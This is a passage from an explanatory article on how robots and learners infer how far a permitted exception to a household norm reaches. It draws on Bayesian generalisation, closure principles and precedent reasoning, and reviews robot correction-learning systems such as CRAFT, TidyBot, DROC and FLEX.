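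Newcomers that only remembered earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the norms, even with a strong model. They did better when a separate component looked for the norm and edited their messages to fit. Wynn and colleagues then gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced. Newcomers that followed the real norm better also copied more of these habits. Components that took sanctions into account reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

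The researchers next made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before each answer. The newcomers kept copying, whereas children copy fewer pointless actions when doing so has a downside. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

Li and colleagues found much less copying. They gave NormGym's other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move, and GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 100% on six of eight norms. It never mistook the habit for the norm, although on one of the other two norms it took the pauses to mean that agents were queueing and giving way. But Li and colleagues had chosen those eight norms because the model already solved them perfectly. The red X also shows exactly who broke the norm and when, whereas a refusal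 to answer could be a response to anything in the message.

Wynn and colleagues suggest that a learner should ask whether the group would still have punished a message without a particular feature. A learner can use the same question to find an exception. If Mira objects when Jonas takes a clean mug but not when he takes a dirty one, and little else differs between the two evenings, the dirt probably explains the exception.

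## How far should one permitted exception reach?

Even if the robot is sure that Mira made an exception for her dirty mug, it still has to decide what else she would let it take. Suppose Mira keeps 48 things in the flat, including 12 pieces of kitchenware, 6 of them dirty. The four readings of her permission then cover the mug alone, the 6 dirty pieces, all 12 pieces of kitchenware, or all 48 things, and each reading includes everything in the smaller ones. Psychologists have studied how people generalise from so few examples, and legal theorists have studied how far one decision binds later ones.

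### The size principle

Suppose Mira calls the robot over and picks out the mug as an example of what it may take. If she means all her things, she could have picked any of 48 items, so the chance of her picking this mug was 1 in 48. If she means her dirty dishes, the chance was 1 in 6, and if she means only this mug, she had no other choice. Smaller readings therefore predict her choice better. For n examples D, the likelihood of a hypothesis h is

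$$P(D \mid h) = \left[\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right]^n$$

as long as h covers all of them. If it doesn't, the likelihood is zero. This is the *size principle*. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, explains it with a friend who picks one of several dice, with six to ten sides, and rolls it 12 times without getting more than a five. Any of the dice could do that, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do it as the ten-sided one.

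If all four readings start out equally likely, Mira's examples change their probabilities as follows:

| Mira picks out | This mug | Dirty dishes | Kitchenware | All her things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dirty mug | 79% | 13% | 7% | 2% |
| Then a dirty plate | 0% | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| Then a dirty bowl | 0% | 89% | 11% | 0.2% |

The plate rules out the narrowest reading, so the robot adopts the next narrowest. It doesn't adopt a broader one that includes clean dishes, because if that reading were right, it would be a coincidence that Mira picked two dirty dishes.

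The results in the table depend on which readings the robot considers. Suppose it also considers "the mug and the plate, and nothing else". That reading covers two items, so after the second example it is nine times as likely as "dirty dishes". Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, repeat a warning from the psychologists Xu and Tenenbaum. If every logically possible hypothesis has the same prior, the most probable one is always the one that covers only the examples seen so far, and the learner never generalises. A useful learner needs a prior that favours natural groupings such as dirty dishes over arbitrary lists.

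The sizes also depend on what Mira was choosing from. If she was choosing among the things on her desk and the mug was the only dirty dish in sight, "this mug" and "dirty dishes" each left her one option. Her choice then favours neither over the other, but it still counts against the two broader readings if there were other things on the desk.

### When the robot picks the example

That evening, the robot stopped in front of the mug without Mira picking it, so her "go ahead" has a likelihood of 1 under all four readings, whatever their size. Cognitive scientists call this *weak sampling*. In *strong sampling*, the teacher draws examples from the rule itself. The next table starts from equal priors again and assumes that Mira's verdicts are never misleading.

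| Robot reaches for | Mira's verdict | This mug | Dirty dishes | Kitchenware | All her things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty mug | Yes | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Dirty plate | Yes | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Dirty bowl | Yes | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Clean teapot | No | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The robot learns nothing from the bowl, because all the remaining readings allow it. If it wrongly applied the size principle to these three approvals, it would be 89% sure that the exception covers only dirty dishes. That confidence would come from the robot's habit of reaching for dirty dishes, since Mira never had the chance to approve anything else.

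When the robot chooses, a yes also can't make the broadest reading less likely. With the priors from the earlier example (30%, 40%, 20% and 10%), the chance that Mira has given up her whole rule stays at 10% after the mug and rises to 14% after the plate, because the second yes rules out the narrowest reading. Only a refusal can lower that chance, so until Mira refuses something, any caution about her sketchbook has to come from the prior. A robot could avoid the problem by storing permission for only this mug, but it would then have to ask about every dish.

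Many conversations mix the two cases. Suppose the robot reaches for the mug and Mira says "yes, and take that plate too". She chose the plate but not the mug, so the size principle applies only to the plate. Starting from equal priors, the robot should be 62% sure of "dirty dishes", compared with 33% if it had reached for the plate unprompted. The robot therefore needs to remember who brought up each object as well as what Mira said about it.

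Even when Mira makes the choice, she may not mean it as an example. If she asks for the mug because she wants to drink from it, we can infer little from her choice about how far the exception reaches.

### What people infer from a few examples

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) proposed that children use the size principle to learn moral rules. A rule against breaking promises might only forbid a child to break promises, or it might also require the child to stop others from breaking theirs. If adults correct children only for their own broken promises, the narrower rule explains the corrections better. Nichols and colleagues argue that children can therefore learn such distinctions from little evidence, without an innate moral grammar or a special emotional reaction.

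In their experiments, people saw just one example of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule by intentionally causing an outcome. From that example, they concluded that the rule was *act-based*, meaning it forbids causing the outcome but not allowing it. If Mira's rule is act-based, the robot must leave her things alone but doesn't have to stop Jonas from taking them.

Partington and colleagues tested the size principle by varying the size of a group. They told 480 adults about an island with roughly 100 inhabitants, divided into Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and labelled each one as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

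If the rule applied to everyone, it would be a striking coincidence for all four examples to come from a small group, but much less surprising for them all to come from a large one. The table compares how often adults extended the rule to the other group with the predictions of a Bayesian learner that starts out treating the narrow and wide rules as equally likely. In the last row, the island had only one group, and participants judged an outsider.

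| Share of islanders in the highlighted group | Model | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% |

The adults' judgements moved in the predicted direction. Both groups wore ribbons equally often in every version, so a simple tendency to assume that each group has its own rules couldn't explain the change. But adults extended the rule far more often than the model did. Partington and colleagues interpret this as a prior in favour of inclusive rules, but don't specify its exact nature.

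A single prior doesn't fit the numbers well, though. It would have to favour the wide rule by about 240 to 1 to match the first row, but only 10 to 1 for the second and about 2 to 1 for the third. Another possibility is that people gave the examples less weight. If four examples together counted as only 0.6 of an independent one, a learner with equal priors would extend the rule 28%, 40% and 47% of the time in the first three rows, almost exactly as the adults did. That learner would still extend it 50% of the time in the last row, so people also seem to lean somewhat towards wide rules. These are averages over many people, and individuals may have reasoned in different ways.

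The two explanations suggest different designs for a robot. A strong prior for wide exceptions would make it generalise broadly from the first example. Discounting would make it slow to narrow an exception when several similar examples arrive together. Discounting seems sensible for Mira, who might hand over three dirty mugs at once because she is clearing her desk, which is closer to one decision than to three.

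Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children, who extended the rule in 52% of cases when the group was 20% of the island and 55% when it was 80%. The seven- and eight-year-olds responded to group size much as adults did. The five- and six-year-olds gave inclusive yes/no judgements at both group sizes, although the rules they stated in their own words varied somewhat with group size.

These experiments all test whom or what a ban covers. A learner that extends a ban too far gives up some things it could have done, while one that extends an exception too far does things that people object to. People may well be more careful with exceptions, so how freely they extend a rule about ribbons is weak evidence that Mira would want the robot to extend her permission just as freely.

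### Expectations carried over from other rules

If the prior matters so much, the robot needs a good source for it, such as the other rules it has learned. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) studied *overhypotheses*, which are general expectations about what rules are like. They suggest that people assume new rules are act-based because most of the rules they already know are.

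In their first study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three *consequence-based* ones, which also forbid allowing the outcome. Those who learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think the next rule was also consequence-based. In the second study, learning three consequence-based rules had more effect than learning one. The third study used laws that punish accidents, and participants who saw them were more likely to think a new rule also covered accidents.

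Mira's robot could learn in the same way how broad her exceptions tend to be. Suppose it thinks that either nine out of ten of her exceptions cover a whole kind of thing or nine out of ten cover a single item, and that these are equally likely. A new exception then has a 50% chance of covering a kind. If the robot learns that anyone may take her old newspapers, that chance rises to 82%. After two more such exceptions, for her empty bottles and dirty laundry, it is 90%.

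This helps most when the robot chose the object itself, because Mira's yes to the mug doesn't change the prior. Having learned about the newspapers, bottles and laundry, the robot could reasonably take a dirty plate after one yes to a mug. But it can't tell from the three earlier exceptions whether the relevant kind is dirty dishes or kitchenware. Those exceptions could also mislead it if the mug was an odd case, perhaps because it belonged to Mira's office and she wanted it out of the flat.

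The robot also has to decide whether an exception holds for other people's things. Ayars and Nichols found in *Rational learners and metaethics* that people use consensus as evidence about whether a moral claim is true universally or only relative to some group. If everyone in the flat lets the robot take their dirty dishes, it could reasonably expect a new flatmate to allow it too. If Jonas objects and Mira doesn't, the robot should store the exception as applying only to Mira's dishes.

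### Is everything else allowed or forbidden?

Nobody will mention every object in the flat, so the robot needs a default for the ones left out. Researchers call such defaults *closure principles*. *Natural liberty* allows anything that no rule forbids, while *residual prohibition* forbids anything that no rule permits.

In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols (2017) taught people small sets of rules to see whether they would assume that acts the rules didn't mention were allowed or forbidden. In an early experiment with 114 participants, those who learned prohibitions tended to treat other acts as allowed, while those who learned permissions showed no clear default. In later experiments, reported in *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) found, as predicted, that people who learned prohibitions inferred that other acts were allowed, and people who learned permissions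 inferred that other acts were forbidden.

*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication that shows how strong the effect can be. Participants read about a farm with red, blue, yellow and green barns and only two rules for its mice. The rules allowed mice to visit the red and yellow barns in one group's version and forbade it in the other's. Both groups then rated whether a mouse could visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average was 1.9 after the two permissions and 5.7 after the two prohibitions, although neither set of rules mentioned the green barn.

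The researchers explain this by *pedagogical sampling*, the assumption that a teacher knows the rules and chooses the most informative things to say. If Mira allows six of her 48 things, a helpful teacher in her place would list the six permissions rather than the 42 bans. A learner who hears permissions can therefore infer that they are the exceptions and that everything else is forbidden.

As with the size principle, this works only if Mira chooses what to mention. Suppose the robot reaches for her teapot, her sketchbook and her headphones, and she refuses each time. It shouldn't conclude that everything else is permitted, because the robot chose those three objects and she might have refused all 48.

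In a comparison by Gaus and Nichols, people who learned one permission and one prohibition still tended to assume that an act was allowed unless a rule forbade it. They answered much more like people who had learned only prohibitions than like people who had learned only permissions. One participant wrote of the green barn that "until expressed it is allowed". Nichols and Gaus also found that people were less inclined to make this assumption if the act might be harmful.

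The robot in Mira's flat probably needs both defaults. In general it can assume liberty, since otherwise it would have to ask before opening a cupboard. Where Mira's rule applies, it should assume residual prohibition, so that a permission lifts only part of the ban. Tan and colleagues' ownership learner has only the first default, so it could end up free to take Mira's paint-stained apron.

Gaus and Nichols defend natural liberty as the better principle for a whole society. Open societies keep producing new situations, and people can explore them more effectively if they don't need permission first. The argument is weaker for a robot handling someone else's belongings. Mira gains little when the robot experiments with her sketchbooks, and she is the one who suffers if an experiment goes wrong.

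The default can also depend on who is learning. Adults whom Stegall and colleagues told that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns tended to think the green barn wasn't forbidden. But 23 of 33 children aged four to six who heard the same obligations said that Marky couldn't go there. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), with 120 children of the same ages, found that children under about five who learned prohibitions were also restrictive about new cases. If Mira tells the robot that it has to clear her dirty plates every evening, different listeners might therefore disagree about whether it may clear her dirty cutlery too.

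Residual prohibition keeps the robot away from things outside the exception, but it can't determine where the exception ends. The dirty plate is still forbidden if Mira permitted "the mug" but not if she permitted "dirty dishes", and the default is compatible with both readings.

### Deciding by precedent

Courts face a similar problem when one judgment has to guide the next. *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) argues that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in a particular case, not a rule. On this view, later courts must treat that decision as correct. This explains why a court can *distinguish* a new case, pointing to a relevant difference and deciding it the other way without overruling the old one.

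The philosopher John Horty turned this idea into a formal account, the *reason model*. Each case has reasons for and against an act, and the decision ranks the reason that won above the reasons that lost. Suppose U is the set of considerations that won and W is the set of all the considerations on the losing side. The ranking is then

$$V < Z \quad \text{whenever} \quad V \subseteq W \ \text{ and } \ U \subseteq Z$$

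where V is any set of considerations on the losing side and Z any set on the winning side. Adding further support to the winning side can't weaken it, and removing something from the losing side can't strengthen that side. Later decisions must not reverse any ranking that earlier ones have established.

Suppose Mira lets the robot take the mug because it is a dirty dish. The reasons against taking it were that it is hers and that it was on her desk. By allowing it, she ranks "dirty" and "dish" together above both reasons. The table applies that ranking to four other things the robot might find on her desk.

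| Object | Reasons to take it | Reasons to leave it | Does the mug settle the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty plate | Dirty, a dish | Mira's, on her desk | Yes, the robot may take it |
| Dirty mug beside an open laptop | Dirty, a dish | Mira's, on her desk, might spill on the laptop | No, there is a new reason against |
| Paint-stained apron | Dirty | Mira's, on her desk | No, it isn't a dish |
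| Clean teapot | A dish | Mira's, on her desk | No, it isn't dirty |

In the laptop case, a robot that had learned "dirty dishes may go to the sink" as a fixed exception would apply it to the second mug and reach across the keyboard. In the reason model, either decision is consistent with what Mira said before, because she has never compared a dirty dish with the risk of a spill. A judge would be free to decide, but the robot needs some other principle for open cases, such as leaving the mug and asking.

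Suppose Mira then says, "Leave that one, it might spill." She now ranks avoiding a spill above clearing a dirty dish, and she earlier ranked clearing a dirty dish above leaving her things alone. These rankings are consistent, so the robot keeps the exception but doesn't apply it when a dish might spill. It also learns to leave a dirty mug beside Jonas's open laptop, if the reasons are otherwise the same. But if she says, "Leave that one, it's mine," she ranks leaving her things alone above clearing a dirty dish, which contradicts her first decision. The robot can detect the contradiction even if it can't tell whether she changed her mind or explained herself poorly.

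The model needs no assumption about who chose the example, so it avoids the size principle's problem. But it does need the reason for each decision, and Mira said only "go ahead". If the robot takes her reason to be "it's dirty", the exception covers the apron. A more cautious robot would treat everything in favour of taking the mug as part of her reason. If the mug was a dirty, empty dish that was no longer in use, her decision would settle only cases with all four features and no new reason against taking the item.

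Someone also has to tell the robot which features count as reasons and which outcome each one favors. Otherwise, it could distinguish every new case from a precedent by some trivial difference, such as the day of the week, and no precedent would ever bind it. Courts have this problem too, because a later court can redescribe what an earlier one decided.

Canavotto, Horty and Pacuit have explored this approach for machines. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) summarises their work, including a proposal to design a robot childminder as a possible application. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) describes the resulting body of norms as piecemeal, distributed and responsive to particular circumstances. Different people can contribute decisions as cases come up, without anyone writing a complete rule. That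 suits a shared flat, where Mira and Jonas will never sit down to list exceptions. The childminder was still only an idea, so it provides no evidence of how well such a robot would behave.

### What the statistics may leave out

*Rational rules* (Nichols, 2021) combines many of these ideas into a general theory of moral learning. It uses statistical learning to explain act-based rules, the expectation that new rules will be act-based, the principle of liberty, and the belief that some norms are universal while others are relative to a group. Nichols argues that these learning procedures, which people also use outside morality, are rational.

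May's main objection is about exceptions. Parents tell children not to lie, cheat or steal, but rarely explain the exceptions. May thinks children probably learn the details partly through reinforcement and partly through deliberation. They notice that nobody punishes white lies, and that they aren't much hurt when someone tells them one. A robot can observe what goes unpunished, but it has no belongings, so it can't find out how it feels when someone takes its dirty mug.

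According to May, Nichols accepts that people learn through reinforcement, and claims only that reinforcement can't explain moral judgement unless people also represent rules. Reinforcement and rule learning are easy to combine, since a Bayesian learner can treat feedback such as Mira's silence as evidence about her rule.

May also points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and unwashed dishes. A theory that explains why people infer narrow rules also has to explain the wide rules that forbid these omissions. Nichols answers that learners infer wide rules when they get evidence for them. Mira's "go ahead" may have meant "about time". If she comes home to five more dirty mugs and complains, the robot has evidence that she wanted more than a narrow permission.

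Nativists, who believe that people are born with parts of their moral knowledge, make the more basic objection that the statistical account doesn't explain where its starting concepts, such as *agent*, *intention* and *wrong*, or its candidate rules come from. Showing that a learner could infer a simple rule from a few examples also doesn't show that children do. Real moral knowledge includes rules about self-defence, honest mistakes and unreasonable risk, which are much more complicated than rules about ribbons or barns.

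A robot's designers can build these concepts in, so they don't have to settle how children acquire them. But the complaint about the list of candidates still applies. Partington and colleagues' model compares only two hypotheses, one for each possible scope of the rule. If Mira allowed the mug because she had finished with it, and the robot has no concept of being finished with something, more examples of dirty dishes will make it more confident in the wrong exception.

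May's last criticism is that people also change their moral views by noticing inconsistencies. Many Americans came to accept gay people in general after a child or friend came out, because they couldn't justify accepting one relationship and rejecting others like it. May argues that this change doesn't come from correcting a biased sample. The reason model partly captures this kind of reasoning, since it checks whether two decisions are consistent. Suppose Mira lets the robot take a dirty mug and then stops it from taking a dirty bowl. A statistical learner might narrow the exception to mugs. A robot that checked for consistency would look for a reason against taking the bowl that didn't apply to the mug, and if it found none, it could ask her what the difference was.

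## How well do robot systems judge the reach of a correction?

Every robot that learns from corrections applies each one to some range of situations, even if its designers never chose that range. A robot that looks up similar past scenes extends Mira's permission to desks that look the way hers did that evening, while one that infers a rule extends it to everything the rule covers. Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches in CRAFT and measured what each one added. They tested it only in simulation, with computer-generated house rules and feedback, so no person has yet corrected a robot that uses it.

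### Three predictions about every action

In the earlier example of the glass beside the laptop, near the table's edge, the household's unstated rule might be to keep drinks away from the laptop. A robot that stores only "Not there" may still avoid the old spot after the laptop has moved.

CRAFT predicts in three ways whether an action is acceptable:

- A rule learner weighs about 1,800 candidate rules.
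- A memory finds the three most similar scenes in which the robot got a verdict on the same action, and lets them vote.
- A separate classifier for each action looks for statistical patterns in which objects are present, what colour they are and where they stand. It can pick up some requirements that no rule on the list expresses.

The candidate rules select objects by colour or kind, by position (such as the leftmost), or by whether they have free space around them. Some are structured like a rule with an exception, applying one condition if a certain object is on the table and another if it isn't.

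Each verdict updates the rules' weights by Bayes' theorem, with the same 5% allowance for misleading verdicts as in the teapot example. To see how one verdict changes the weights, suppose the list has only three rules, with invented starting weights, and there are no books near the glass.

| Keep drinks away from | Start | After "Not there" | After the person accepts the old spot |
|---|---|---|---|
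| The laptop | 20% | 46% | 83% |
| The table's edge | 20% | 46% | 4% |
| Books | 60% | 7% | 13% |

The correction "Not there" multiplies the first two weights by 0.95 and the third by 0.05, which gives 0.19, 0.19 and 0.03. Dividing each by their sum, 0.41, gives the middle column. The laptop and the edge are still equally likely explanations. Once the laptop has moved, the rules that allow the old spot have a combined probability of 54%, so a robot that relied on these rules and couldn't ask would put the glass there. If the person accepts this, the laptop becomes a more likely explanation than the edge.

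Before each job, CRAFT also moves every rule's weight 0.2% of the way back to its starting value, so a discredited rule can recover if the household changes its mind.

The three predictors then share the decision according to their record. The weight of predictor c is

$$\omega_c \propto \pi_c \prod_i p_c(y_i)$$

Here $p_c(y_i)$ is the probability that predictor $c$ gave to verdict $y_i$ before the verdict arrived. The starting weight $\pi_c$ is 60% for the rules and 20% each for the memory and the classifier. If the rules gave each of five verdicts a probability of 80% and the memory gave each 60%, the rules' weight would grow from three times the memory's to almost 13 times.

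This causes trouble when a familiar scene recurs. Suppose Mira refused the clean teapot yesterday, and today the robot mistakes it for a dirty plate. If the robot's rules have a good record, they will outweigh the memory of her refusal. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a gate that makes the robot rely on memory alone when it has a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene.

CRAFT picks the action with the highest probability and holds off if that probability is below 50%. It records whether an action physically succeeded separately from whether it was acceptable, so if the robot drops a glass on the way, it learns nothing about where glasses belong.

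### What rules and memory each add

The main study used 150 simulated tabletops, each with its own hidden rule. Each run had 40 jobs. In the first four, the robot received a verdict on every option. In the other 36, it received a verdict only on the action it took, and gained or lost one point for it. Zhang and colleagues removed the entire family of rules that included the hidden rule from CRAFT's list, so CRAFT could only approximate the true rule. They compared it with *correction memory*, which looks up similar scenes and has no rules.

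The first figure in each table cell is from runs in which every scene was new, and the second is from runs in which about 62% of jobs repeated a scene.

| Learner | Average score per job | Wrong actions per 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Correction memory | 0.490 / 0.597 | 15.1 / 9.4 |
| CRAFT | 0.564 / 0.650 | 12.4 / 6.9 |
| Correction memory, may ask | 0.532 / 0.651 | 13.0 / 7.1 |
| CRAFT, may ask | 0.583 / 0.681 | 11.1 / 5.2 |
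| A robot that knows the rule | 0.864 / 0.853 | – |

A robot given the rule still scores below 1, because some scenes offer no acceptable action. When it asked no questions, CRAFT closed about a fifth of the gap in score between correction memory and this robot, in both kinds of run. Its lead over correction memory was reliable but small: in a typical run of new scenes, CRAFT took about 25 acceptable actions, compared with 23 for correction memory and 31 for the robot given the rule. Two further sets of 150 tabletops gave similar leads.

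One of those sets shows where the gain came from. The scores differ a little from the first table because the tabletops were different.

| Parts in use | New scenes | Repeated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Correction memory alone | 0.492 | 0.653 |
| Rules and classifier | 0.551 | 0.621 |
| Rules, classifier and memory | 0.565 | 0.656 |
| The same, with the gate | 0.573 | 0.699 |

On new scenes, the rules provided most of the improvement. On repeated scenes, rules without memory did worse than memory alone, and adding memory to the vote only matched memory alone. Adding the gate improved on that result. A household robot would need both rules and memory, since it sees the same desk every day, usually with different things on it.

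The gain doesn't depend on this particular list of rules. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the list with Popper, an inductive logic programming system, the combination beat Popper alone by 0.072 on new scenes and 0.087 on repeated ones.

Many of the remaining errors came from poor perception. The robot usually recognised which objects were present, but its estimates of their positions were off by about 4 cm, and it often misread the colour of objects that the researchers had recoloured. Giving the rules and classifier the true facts raised their score on new scenes from 0.551 to 0.682, a bigger gain than CRAFT's lead over correction memory. A robot that can't tell a dirty plate from a patterned one will misapply Mira's exception even if it has learned the exception perfectly.

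CRAFT's advantage also shrank when no candidate on the list could express the hidden rule. In that case, it scored 0.263 on new scenes, compared with 0.231 for correction memory and 0.478 for a robot that knew the rule.

### Asking, and failing to ask

In the runs with questions, a robot could ask up to three. Each one took the usual half point off its score and revealed the verdict on every option in the scene. The robot asked when its best action had a probability between 25% and 75%.

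On new scenes, CRAFT asked 1.65 questions per run, compared with 2.79 for correction memory, and took 14% fewer wrong actions. On repeated scenes, it took 27% fewer. Asking questions raised correction memory's score more than CRAFT's, so it doesn't explain CRAFT's lead. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing questions by what they would reveal about a correction's reach, but this worked no better than asking when the system was unsure.

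That rule fails when a robot is confidently wrong. In an early demonstration, a simulated arm had to put a bowl on a white plate. After six jobs, the correct plate changed to the blue one without warning. The robot kept choosing white and made three wrong placements. Its confidence fell only to about 84%, so it never asked. No scene was similar enough to an earlier one for the gate to apply, so the errors came from the rule learner, not the stored cases.

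In some runs of the 150-tabletop study, the rule also changed halfway through without warning. After the change, on repeated scenes without questions, CRAFT scored 0.298 and correction memory 0.317. The gate now lowered CRAFT's score because it let verdicts from before the change decide, while correction memory gave older verdicts less weight. The gap was small, and on another set of tabletops CRAFT stayed slightly ahead, at 0.372 to 0.351. But neither method adapted well, since a robot that knew the new rule would have scored almost 0.9. When every scene was new and both methods could ask questions, CRAFT led by 0.167 after the change.

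Zhang and colleagues tested a partial remedy. When the robot hears "no" to an action, it deletes any earlier "yes" to the same action in a scene with the same perceived facts. This raised the score after a rule change from 0.351 to 0.378, which closed about 5% of the gap to the score with full knowledge of the new rule. The remedy would help if Mira withdrew her permission, but not if she allowed something she had previously refused, because the robot never deletes an old "no". A robot that holds off from an action also gets no verdict on it, so it may never learn that a refusal has lapsed.

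### Early language-model systems

CRAFT has to infer a correction's reach from verdicts alone. When people say more than a verdict, a language model can use their words and its general knowledge. Two systems from 2023 introduced much of this approach. They used GPT-3 and GPT-4, so their scores are outdated, but their methods and errors are still relevant.

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that puts away objects from the floor. A person gives a few examples, such as yellow shirts and white socks going in the drawer, and black and dark purple shirts in the closet. A language model summarises them as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. This rule determines how the examples extend to new objects.

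Across 96 written scenarios, a model that first summarized the examples put 91.2% of new objects in the right place. The same model scored 78.5% when it went straight from the examples to the new objects, and 97.5% when a person wrote the summary. The most common error was too narrow a reach, where the summary only listed the objects in the examples. Sometimes the model was too broad about places, and merged the top and bottom drawers into "drawers".

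About a third of the scenarios contained something like an exception, for instance shirts on the sofa but all other clothes in the closet. TidyBot got 90.1% right in these, close to its overall score. However, it had two examples for each place, so it saw both the shirts and the other clothes. Mira's robot has only one "go ahead" and has to guess which cases it doesn't cover.

On a real robot, TidyBot put away 85.0% of objects. The language model chose the right place for every object the robot located, so the failures came from finding, recognising and handling objects.

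DROC, which Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023) presented in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, learns from verbal corrections people give while the robot works. Suppose a one-armed robot picks up a pair of scissors before opening the drawer they belong in, and a person tells it to open the drawer first. GPT-4 revises the plan, then writes down what might apply to later tasks, for example that the robot can hold only one thing at a time.

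DROC sets the reach of a correction twice, when the model writes the lesson and when it decides which stored lessons suit a new task. Even if an exception is written well, the robot can fail to retrieve it when it applies, or retrieve it too often and apply it too widely. For physical skills, DROC also compares images, because the right way to pull a drawer, for example, depends on its handle.

The table shows how many corrections people still had to give on new tasks. The comparison system reused saved plans without extracting any lessons.

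| What the robot had to carry over | DROC | Saved plans |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
| What is physically possible | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| Facts about the scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

These averages come from seven pairs of tasks on a real robot arm, with three trials each. In each pair, the lesson from one task was meant to help with the other. The test could therefore detect a lesson applied too narrowly, but it wasn't designed to detect one applied too broadly. Applying an exception too broadly is the error that would make Mira lose her sketchbook.

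### Editing what the robot attends to

Some current robots don't keep corrections. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), one sentence from a person can restore a robot's success after its workspace has shifted, but every new shift or task needs a new sentence. The paper describes retaining what the person meant and extending it to other situations as an open problem.

Lee, Dennler and colleagues (2026) address this problem directly in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*. Their system, FLEX, keeps a list of features that the robot uses to plan its movements, such as its distance from a bowl. After a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can edit the list by adding the distance to the laptop, generalising "laptop" to "electronics", and removing the irrelevant distance to the bowl. The robot then learns from demonstrations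 how much each feature matters.

The researchers tested each kind of edit in simple grid worlds. In the table, 1 is ideal behaviour and 0 is the worst possible.

| Edits that the correction called for | FLEX | A system that only adds features | One request for a new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

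FLEX did worst at generalising when a correction needed only one edit. In separate trials of single edits, the model made the wrong change 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when removing. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit, though a wrong edit would not necessarily change what the robot does.

A sequence of table scenes shows how such an error can stay hidden. A phone lies so close to a laptop that a robot avoiding the laptop also avoids the phone, and the person says they are satisfied. When the laptop is taken away, the robot carries coffee over the phone. As with the laptop and the table's edge in CRAFT's example, the first scene was consistent with both readings. FLEX needs a second correction, "Don't spill on my phone too", before it generalises to electronics.

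FLEX also depends on the descriptions its designers provide. Its entry for the laptop lists "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the language model generalises by choosing among such properties. CRAFT similarly chooses from a list of rules, but it waits for more verdicts where the language model uses common sense. Common sense is faster when a preference is widespread, but Lee and colleagues say that it fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. If Mira doesn't mind coffee near her old laptop but wants it nowhere near her sketchbook, the model's first guess will probably be wrong.

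Twelve people also tried FLEX by typing corrections while watching a simulated robot. They rated it higher than the system that only adds features, both at understanding what they wanted and at avoiding unintended changes. But the researchers told them which preference to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The study therefore tested how ordinary people word corrections, but not the rules they would choose themselves, which might be odder.

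*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations. A language model compares what a person did with what a default planner would have done, and describes the person's likely purpose. If the person packed a paintbrush for an art class, the model might describe the purpose as packing art supplies. The robot would then pack modelling clay too, but not a dish scrubber that merely looks like the paintbrush. If the model described the purpose as packing painting supplies, the robot would leave the clay behind. The reach of the demonstration therefore depends on how broadly the model describes its purpose, just as Mira's permission depends on whether the robot infers that she wanted clean dishes or a clear desk.

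### Whose correction, and for how long?

A correction's reach also extends across people and time. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMO, a system that pools corrections from many users. If someone says the robot hit the table, MEMO may store general advice to stay at a safe height, which the robot can use in any task. A background process later groups related entries and removes repetitive or contradictory ones.

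Removing contradictory corrections makes sense for physical skills, where two conflicting tips about a door handle probably mean that one is wrong, but it could be harmful for norms. "Leave Mira's things alone" and "take Mira's mug" also look contradictory, and a process that removed the second would delete the exception.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how long an instruction lasts in *CarryOn*. Their planner stores lasting preferences in a profile for each user and keeps temporary instructions in the current conversation. When a user changes a preference, the planner replaces or removes the old entry. In tests on a real sandwich-making robot, the robot got all 24 subtasks right when they depended on a preference from an earlier conversation, and 20 of 24 right after the user revised the preference. With two users' profiles in memory, it followed the preferences of the user making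 the request in 16 of 18 subtasks.

By "go ahead", Mira could mean tonight or every night. If such a planner treats her words as temporary, she'll have to repeat them tomorrow. If it treats them as a revised preference, it has to write the new entry carefully, because replacing "do not move Mira's things" with "Mira's things may go to the sink" would repeal the rule when she had only made one exception to it.

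### CRAFT against language-model agents

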